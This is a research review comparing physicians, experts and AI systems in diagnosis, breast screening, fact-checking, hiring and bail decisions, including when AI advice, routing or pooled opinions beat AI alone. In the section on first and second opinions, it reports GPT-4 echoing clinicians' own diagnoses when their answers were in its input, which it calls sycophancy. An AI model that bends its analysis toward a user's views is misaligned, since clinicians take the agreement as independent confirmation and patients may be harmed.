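Physicians with GPT-4 may have matched GPT-4 alone in this trial because its lead over unaided physicians was smaller, at about 7 points compared with 16 in the trial of diagnosis. The difference in subject matter is a less convincing explanation, since physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than those without it on this trial's diagnostic questions.

### Prompting, anchoring and discounting

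Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians might have done better with training in how to prompt GPT-4. Of the 50 participants, 14 had used a language model only once or never. Participants who used language models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less frequent users scored half a point lower with it, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

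If clinicians see the same answer that researchers score as AI alone, poor prompting cannot explain any shortfall in their accuracy relative to the AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, with 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France. Clinicians in the AI group diagnosed complex kidney cases, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and could revise their answers. Researchers counted an answer as correct if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the right one.

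Clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time, clinicians with AI 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. Clinicians with AI did worse than GPT-5 alone almost entirely because they rejected correct advice. When a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, the clinician corrected the error only 85 of 178 times. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion.

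Accuracy in the AI group rose from 25.4% before clinicians saw the suggestion to 57.5% after. This rise probably overstates the benefit, because clinicians in the other group, who expected no help, reached 37.2%. The 20-point difference between the two randomly assigned groups is a better estimate.

Rejecting so much correct advice is under-reliance, which can have at least two causes. One is anchoring, in which a clinician who has settled on a diagnosis interprets later information as supporting it. Another is discounting, in which a clinician gives advice too little weight because it comes from someone else, even without a firm diagnosis of their own. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews by Kerman and colleagues, in which physicians tended to check a chatbot's output against their own reasoning. This protects against obvious errors, but it can also lead physicians to reject a correct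 diagnosis they would never have considered themselves.

The nephrology trial can't separate the two causes, because everyone in the AI group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. If the main problem is that physicians anchor on their own diagnosis, they should do better when they see the AI's answer first.

Training might reduce both problems. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite Qazi and colleagues' trial in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. That gain does not show how much the course contributed.

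### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if clinicians see AI advice before or after answering, using 70 clinicians and the six vignettes from the 2024 trial. They wrote a detailed prompt that set GPT-4 up as a diagnostic partner, so clinicians only had to paste in the case. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in their answers along with the case. GPT-4 could then summarize where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis, and clinicians could discuss this with the model before giving a final answer.

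Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% with ordinary resources alone. The 75% comes from the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second, before they saw it, so their improvement to 82% includes anything they would have gained from a second look at the case.

AI alone averaged 87%. The 90% in the paper's abstract is the rounded median, while the scores for clinicians are averages. The average for AI alone was 2 points higher than for clinicians who saw its opinion first and 5 points higher than for those who saw it second. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between AI alone and the teams.

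This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2024 trial because the AI-alone score comes from 30 analyses that GPT-4 produced for clinicians during this trial. It may slightly understate the AI's performance, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

Seeing the AI's opinion first had a small and uncertain advantage overall, but the advantage was 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an interval from 1 to 16. Anchoring on one's own diagnosis may therefore do the most harm to the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Alternatively, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first may have anchored on it.

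The order also affected GPT-4. It was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's answers. But when those answers were in the input, GPT-4's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when they were not. The sample was small, with 58 cases from two vignettes. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy, and researchers have linked this to training on human ratings.

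A clinician who treats such agreement as independent confirmation is double-counting. Almost all participants said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence. Because GPT-4's advice changed with the order, the difference between the two groups reflects more than the clinicians' anchoring.

Clinicians with AI scored higher in the later trial than in the 2024 trial, although GPT-4 by itself did not, which suggests that the new design helped. But the clinicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI, as 27 of 70 used it at least weekly, compared with 8 of 50 in the 2024 trial. Among clinicians who saw the AI's advice second, the advice raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered it in 12.

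### Rare diseases

Most physicians seldom see any particular rare disease, so a model trained on a large amount of medical text should have an advantage. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic physicians 40 written cases, each of a different disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% right by itself. After seeing its leading diagnosis and five alternatives, senior physicians improved from 58.7% to 83.3% and intermediate ones from 42.2% to 68.8%. Both groups remained less accurate than the model.

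The physicians never replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, but they left many errors uncorrected. Of their 1,680 first answers, 872 were wrong. The model was wrong on four cases, so it had the right diagnosis for at least 704 of those answers. Physicians corrected 435, which means they kept at least 269 wrong diagnoses after seeing the right one.

Li and colleagues had the same physicians judge the same cases twice on one day, rather than randomly assigning physicians to work with or without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The cases came from a registry's descriptions of each disease's symptoms, which may be tidier than individual patients' histories and so easier for a language model to diagnose.

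In another study of rare diseases, some physicians with AI did outperform AI alone. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested nine physicians on 110 hospital records of neurological and metabolic diseases. Two weeks later, the physicians judged the same records again with help from RareSeek-R1, a model that looks up links between genes, symptoms and diseases. RareSeek-R1 alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 58.2% of cases.

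| Physicians | Without AI | With AI | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junior | 37.6% | 54.5% | 3.7 points lower |
| 3 mid-level | 47.9% | 59.7% | 1.5 points higher |
| 3 senior | 57.6% | 67.0% | 8.8 points higher |

The senior physicians were about as accurate as the model before they saw its output, and clearly more accurate afterwards. This is the best example of complementarity in these trials, though it depends on three people. The trial also had no control group that judged the records twice without AI, so some of the seniors' 9-point gain may come from reviewing the records a second time.

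The senior physicians in the orthopaedic study had almost the same unaided accuracy, 58.7%, but their model was right 90% of the time, and they remained less accurate than it even when they used it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different diseases and cases, but it fits the wider evidence, where teams tend to beat AI alone only when the human is about as accurate as the AI or better.

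*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed. Those who could use RaDaR, another specialised model, as well as the internet diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those with the internet alone. The researchers did not report RaDaR's own score on these cases. On a set of records from the same hospital, its five suggestions included the right diagnosis 66.9% of the time, but that is an easier test than giving one final diagnosis. The trial therefore shows that physicians did better with RaDaR than without it, but not whether they did better than RaDaR alone.

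Physicians with RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for physicians without it. That could be dangerous in a clinic, where a confident physician may not order the test that would reveal the error.

### False reliance and citations

Some language models cite sources so that physicians can check the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such checks work. Their system, CORA, uses Meta's Llama-4 Scout model and shows passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook alongside its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it and then gave a final answer.

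Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they did not outperform CORA. CORA was right on 86.4% of the pool of questions from which the researchers drew the sample. The published counts imply that it was right 87.5% of the time on the questions as the physicians received them.

The table covers the 219 answers in which either the physician's first choice or CORA's was right, but not both.

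| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 121 | 50 |
| Physician switched to the right answer | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 23 | 25 |
| Physician kept the right answer | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians accepted more correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. Chanda and colleagues call the second effect false reliance. Physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question.

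Physicians under-relied on the advice more often than they over-relied on it, rejecting right advice 61 times and accepting wrong advice 17 times. Even when no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table. Physicians' final answers were right in only 40 of the 75, so their distrust lost more correct answers than it saved.

These results do not prove that the citations caused the errors. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more generously. The researchers did not vary citation quality at random, and the 35% figure comes from only 23 answers.

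### The format of explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, assigned different explanations at random. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

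Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group, with a 95% interval from 5 to 19. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could both be due to chance. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When it gave a ranked list, its first diagnosis was right 65% of the time, and the list included the right one 80% of the time.

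Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise errors, but their data support this only in comparison with a ranked list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists did so 30% of the time, about the same as with the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). The list may look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth possibility.

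Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4's own diagnoses more accurate, so these radiologists received better advice. Their advantage over the other AI groups remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where format could matter most.

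### Scores for assisted physicians and AI alone

The table compares assisted physicians with AI alone in each trial. Scores are medians for Goh and colleagues and averages or shares of correct answers for the other trials. Because the cases and scoring differ between trials, scores are comparable only within a row. AI alone scored higher in every comparison except those with the mid-level and senior physicians that Yang and colleagues tested. However, the differences in the treatment trial and in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance.

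| Trial | Model | Assisted physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | GPT-4 | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step format | GPT-4 | 12.2 points above unaided radiologists, but below AI alone | 80% |
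| Yang and colleagues | RareSeek-R1 | 54.5% (junior), 59.7% (mid-level), 67.0% (senior) | 58.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, rare diseases | RaDaR | 49.4% | Not reported |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% (intermediate), 83.3% (senior) | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, using Llama-4 Scout | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from counts) |

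## Dividing cases and pooling independent opinions

In most of the experiments on radiologists, dermatologists and physicians, a person saw the AI's answer and decided how far to trust it. Two other arrangements avoid that decision. In the first, a rule sends each case to the AI or to a person, or sets how many people examine it. In the second, people and AI systems answer separately, and a formula combines their answers. Both are human-AI teams, but neither gives one expert the final say on every case.

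### Sending each case to the AI or to a clinician

Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy for chest X-rays usually gave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that divides cases this way. A diagnostic AI first scores how suspicious each scan looks. If the score falls within a certain band, called the deferral region, clinicians read the scan without AI. Otherwise, the AI's answer is final.

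To choose the band, CoDoC needs past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's unaided decision and the true outcome. It estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better. Someone also has to decide how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm, because that affects whether the AI or the clinician does better.

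A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that performs best on the past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many pairs perform equally well, and the one chosen may do badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large sets of past cases, but CoDoC did better with a small set.

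The main test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. UK screening uses double reading, in which two people read every mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
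| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When CoDoC deferred to the first reader, it found almost as many cancers as AI alone and would have reduced callbacks for more tests from 70 to 44 per 1,000 women. It needed about 15 human readings per 100 women. When it deferred to double reading, it slightly outperformed double reading on both cancer detection and callbacks, and cut readings by two thirds.

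Other settings of CoDoC raised sensitivity to as much as 72.6%, but at a specificity of 91.8%, lower than that of AI alone. Dvijotham and colleagues treated a loss of up to 5 points of specificity as acceptable. In this population, a 5-point loss means about 49 more false alarms per 1,000 women, roughly as many as all the recalls from double reading. The settings in the table are therefore better evidence of complementarity.

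Deferral helped less when the AI was stronger. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. CoDoC raised the specificity of the three weaker systems by 2 to 5 percentage points over AI alone, with almost no loss of sensitivity. It brought no clear improvement for the two strongest systems, which were clearly better than the radiologists on both measures.

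To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral bands and chose them using the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the two strongest systems. The systems' scores did not identify a group of patients for whom the radiologists were much better than the systems.

All these results come from simulations based on decisions that clinicians had already made, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. In real use, clinicians would see only the uncertain scans, and they might read them differently than when they are mixed with hundreds of easy ones. A later system divides CT scans for liver scarring between a model and radiologists. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the model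 was better at diagnosing early scarring, and dividing the scans reduced radiologist readings by 74% to 92%.

### Breast screening with AI support

The largest real-world studies of routing are in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

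*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 29% more cancers with AI support and 44% less work reading mammograms. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A stronger test is whether fewer women later develop cancers that screening should have caught.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading.

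The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though news coverage often describes it as a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support than with double reading (73.8%), according to epocrates.

The German PRAIM study was larger, with 461,818 women, but radiologists chose when to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using the AI with women whose two radiologists both read without it. The software labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal". Its safety net alerted radiologists if they had cleared a scan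 that the AI rated highly suspicious.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a much smaller difference. Some radiologists had used the AI software mainly for scans labelled normal and read the rest without it, so the AI group contained fewer suspicious scans. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, made up about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

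MASAI and PRAIM both compare AI-supported reading with ordinary reading. Neither had a group in which AI alone read the mammograms, so neither can show complementarity. MASAI also combined routing with advice, and we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

### Evidence on AI reading mammograms alone

PRAIM contains some evidence on what radiologists add when the AI is confident. In the AI-supported group, the software labelled 154,891 mammograms normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. In the whole study, about one recall in seven led to a cancer diagnosis.

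Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans the AI labelled normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Reading work would have fallen by 57%. This suggests that AI alone could handle over half of the scans with a small increase in missed cancers, although follow-up may reveal others that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

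The safety net results support using humans on other scans. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had cleared. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) directly tested AI alone in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer by the end of that time, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

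The AI also had higher sensitivity than the final decision after double reading. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women, whereas the services recalled 4.0%, so part of its advantage may come from a lower threshold for recall. The result was clearer for women attending their first screening, because AI alone would have recalled fewer of them than double reading did (7.1% compared with 8.5%) while detecting at least as many cancers.

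These figures may overstate the AI's performance, because they count a flag as correct if the woman's cancer appeared later, even if further tests at the time might have found nothing. When the AI flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked the exact site of the tumour only 58% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. This raised cancer detection by about 18% and reduced reading time by 32%, although more cases went to a third opinion. These changes are again relative to two human readers, not AI alone.

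The same system shows why thresholds need regular checks. Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on older scans. At first it flagged 11% to 12% of women, while first readers flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, but the AI still flagged more women than the readers did. A routing rule with an outdated threshold would send the wrong cases to people, even if the AI still ranked the scans well.

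AI alone therefore appears to be at least as good as one human reader. It is less certain whether AI alone beats double reading, since it did worse on both measures in the CoDoC study, and in the later study it found more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

### Routing by confidence in fact-checking

Routing also produced complementarity on a task without images. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers and an AI system to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI searched the web and checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

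AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, individual workers 75.1% and a majority vote of several workers 80.6%. The researchers then used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the workers' majority vote otherwise. Only 280 sentences went to the workers. They were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so dividing the sentences this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues next tested whether AI assistance helped workers judge the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but misled workers when it was wrong. The only format that clearly raised average accuracy showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's conclusion. Routing with this help reached 91.3%.

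The extra benefit disappeared once the workers had more practice. In a later round, individual workers were right 82.7% of the time without help, and routing uncertain sentences to a majority vote of unaided workers reached 90.3% accuracy. Web evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3% result, because that experiment was open to people who had done the task before.

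Routing, by contrast, kept working as people improved. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably exaggerates the gain. The workers were not professional fact-checkers, and each uncertain sentence needed several workers.

### Pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and partner institutions, tested the pooling of independent answers on open-ended diagnosis, where thousands of answers are possible. Their paper, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 vignettes and 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had submitted to the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. Five language models each listed their five most likely diagnoses for each vignette.

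The researchers first had to recognise when two answers meant the same disease. They matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists synonyms under one code. When an answer had no exact match, they used a language-processing model to find the entry closest in meaning.

A diagnosis then earned 1 point for first place in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The formula multiplied these points by a weight reflecting the accuracy of the model or physician that produced the list. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

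Under this formula, a physician can correct a more accurate model. Suppose the physician has a weight of 1 and the model 1.2. The model ranks appendicitis first and a twisted ovary third, while the physician names only a twisted ovary. Appendicitis gets 1.2 points. A twisted ovary gets 1 from the physician and 0.4 from the model, so it wins with 1.4. The physician's opinion matters most when the model also lists that diagnosis. If the model had not listed a twisted ovary, appendicitis would have won by 1.2 points to 1.

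Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician to any of the models improved accuracy, though the gain was smallest for the best model. Adding physicians to the group of five models also improved accuracy. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

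Part of this advantage could come from group size, since adding a physician to five models makes six opinions. Zöller and colleagues controlled for size only when adding models to groups of physicians. Replacing one physician with either of the two best models worked better than keeping the physician, so these models added more than another human opinion would have. The study did not compare five models and a physician with six models.

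Other results suggest that it also matters that physicians and models make different errors. Combining all five models was no better than using the best one when only the top diagnosis counted. The models also agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. When a model's list lacked the right diagnosis, an individual physician's list contained it 30% to 38% of the time.

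When more physicians were included, group size clearly contributed too. A group of five physicians missed the right diagnosis in 22% of cases, while individual models missed it in 34% to 54%. Hospitals could rarely ask five physicians about each patient, so the result for adding one physician is more relevant to practice.

The models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2) are now badly outdated. Even the best one left the right diagnosis off its list in about a third of cases, which gave physicians many errors to correct. If a newer model missed the diagnosis in only 10% of cases, and a physician still listed it in a third of those, the physician could correct at most about 3 cases in 100. The cases the newer model missed might also be harder for physicians.

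Zöller and colleagues also say that their estimates are probably an upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have favoured interesting cases over common, simple ones. The study is good evidence that adding physicians' input improved the results of models from 2023 and early 2024, but weak evidence that it would do the same for models from late 2026.

### When a rule works better than advice

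The two arrangements can be combined in a rule that needs no weights. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues compared this tiebreak with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, including skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The tiebreak was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

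The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Right final answer with AI advice | 34% | 80% |
| Right final answer with a tiebreak | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. This meant rejecting some correct human answers but accepting a larger number of correct AI answers, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

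However, the averages in the table suggest that the tiebreak was no more accurate than AI alone, even though it beat advice. It settled disagreements correctly in about 21% of all cases, the same share as always accepting the AI's answer. Where advised people did worse than AI alone, the tiebreak narrowed the gap. It worked poorly on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than guessing and some forms of explained advice beat the tiebreak.

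In theory, a tiebreak can improve on an AI that is more accurate than either expert, because it overrules the AI only when both experts independently reject its answer. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. An AI that is right about 94% of the time has the same odds. The tiebreak would therefore raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8% with a 90% accurate AI, but lower it from 97% to 95.0% with a 97% accurate one.

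In practice, errors overlap, which lowers that limit. In the ten datasets, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the first less than half the time. *Tool and Trainer? (2025)*, an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured a similar loss. Majority votes raised the accuracy of unaided people from 67.8% to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent.

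Unlike a fixed tiebreak, routing and weighted pooling can adapt to a better AI. If people were more accurate than the AI on past cases within some range of scores, a rule can send them new cases in that range. If people's answers add only a little information, a formula can give them a small weight. Either method can beat AI alone even when people advised by the same AI do not, because neither requires anyone to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. For the two strongest tuberculosis systems, though, there were almost no cases worth sending to a radiologist.

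## Experts who overrule predictions in courts, hiring and weather forecasting

In most experiments on human-AI teams, researchers decided what the expert could see. At work, experts often have information that the AI system lacks. A hiring manager has interviewed the applicant, for example, and a judge has read the details of the arrest. This information should help them choose which predictions to override. Records of real decisions can show whether it does, although some outcomes are often missing from those records.

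### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg comes from his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Overriding the formula's prediction that the man will go out is justified because his injury is easy to verify, almost certainly keeps him at home, and is missing from the formula's data. Few of the facts that lead experts to reject a prediction are this clear. An interviewer's impression that an applicant lacks drive is also missing from the formula, but it is harder to verify and a much weaker guide to what will happen.

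Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that about 20 studies had compared experts with formulas when Meehl's 1954 book appeared. They define the clinical method as informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Both methods can use the same facts, including an interviewer's ratings, so a formula can draw on what people have noticed. The dispute is over whether a person or a formula should combine the evidence.

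A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and four colleagues covered 136 studies from many fields. Clinicians' informal predictions were more accurate than statistical ones in at most 5% of the studies, according to a later preface to Meehl's book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the other studies, the statistical predictions either tied with the clinicians' or were more accurate.

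These studies compare the human alone with the formula alone. They don't test whether an expert who sees the formula's answer would make more good overrides than bad ones.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Courts and employers often have no record of this, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date and a rejected applicant can't quit the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since outcomes ("labels") exist only for the people a decision-maker selected.

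Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants with low risk scores, but judges detain 20 of them who seem dangerous. Of the 80 whom the judges release, 8 miss a hearing or commit a crime, a rate of 10%. If 6 of the 20 detained defendants would have done the same, the true rate for the algorithm's choices is 14%. A researcher who used the 10% would make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judges had already detained some of the people it would have wrongly released.

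### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but did not have to follow them. The records from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

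The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid for training and the median completed job lasted only 99 days. New workers stayed about 25% longer after a location introduced the test. Managers therefore did better with the test than without it, which is augmentation.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager made exceptions, meaning hires of lower-scoring applicants ahead of higher-scoring ones. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each yellow hire went ahead of two rejected greens, which makes 4 exceptions. The maximum would be 25, if all five yellows were hired ahead of all five greens, so the exception rate is 16%. The average rate in the real data was 22%.

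Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, new workers stayed about 6% less time when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

Nobody knows how long the rejected greens would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved it by finding applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who were hired there later. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds first was clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.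 However, applicants who were hired later may have been better than those who were never hired.

The data also don't record job offers, so a yellow hire looks like an exception even if every green applicant turned the job down. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but at the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

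No firm in the study hired strictly by the test, so the study did not directly measure AI alone. Managers who overrode the test more did worse, but this does not show that banning overrides would have worked best. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that private knowledge may be worth more in skilled jobs.

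### Judges who override a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closer to testing complementarity. It covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

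By law, these judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested for a new crime, so researchers have a clear standard for judging accuracy. At sentencing, a judge may have several aims, and a decision that looks like a bad prediction may reflect a different goal.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's choices with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Under this method, a judge does worse than the algorithm only by choosing riskier people to release, not by being more lenient than its designers.

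Angelova and colleagues dealt with selective labels by using the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar groups of people. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if everyone below that score were released. The researchers repeated this calculation at many scores.

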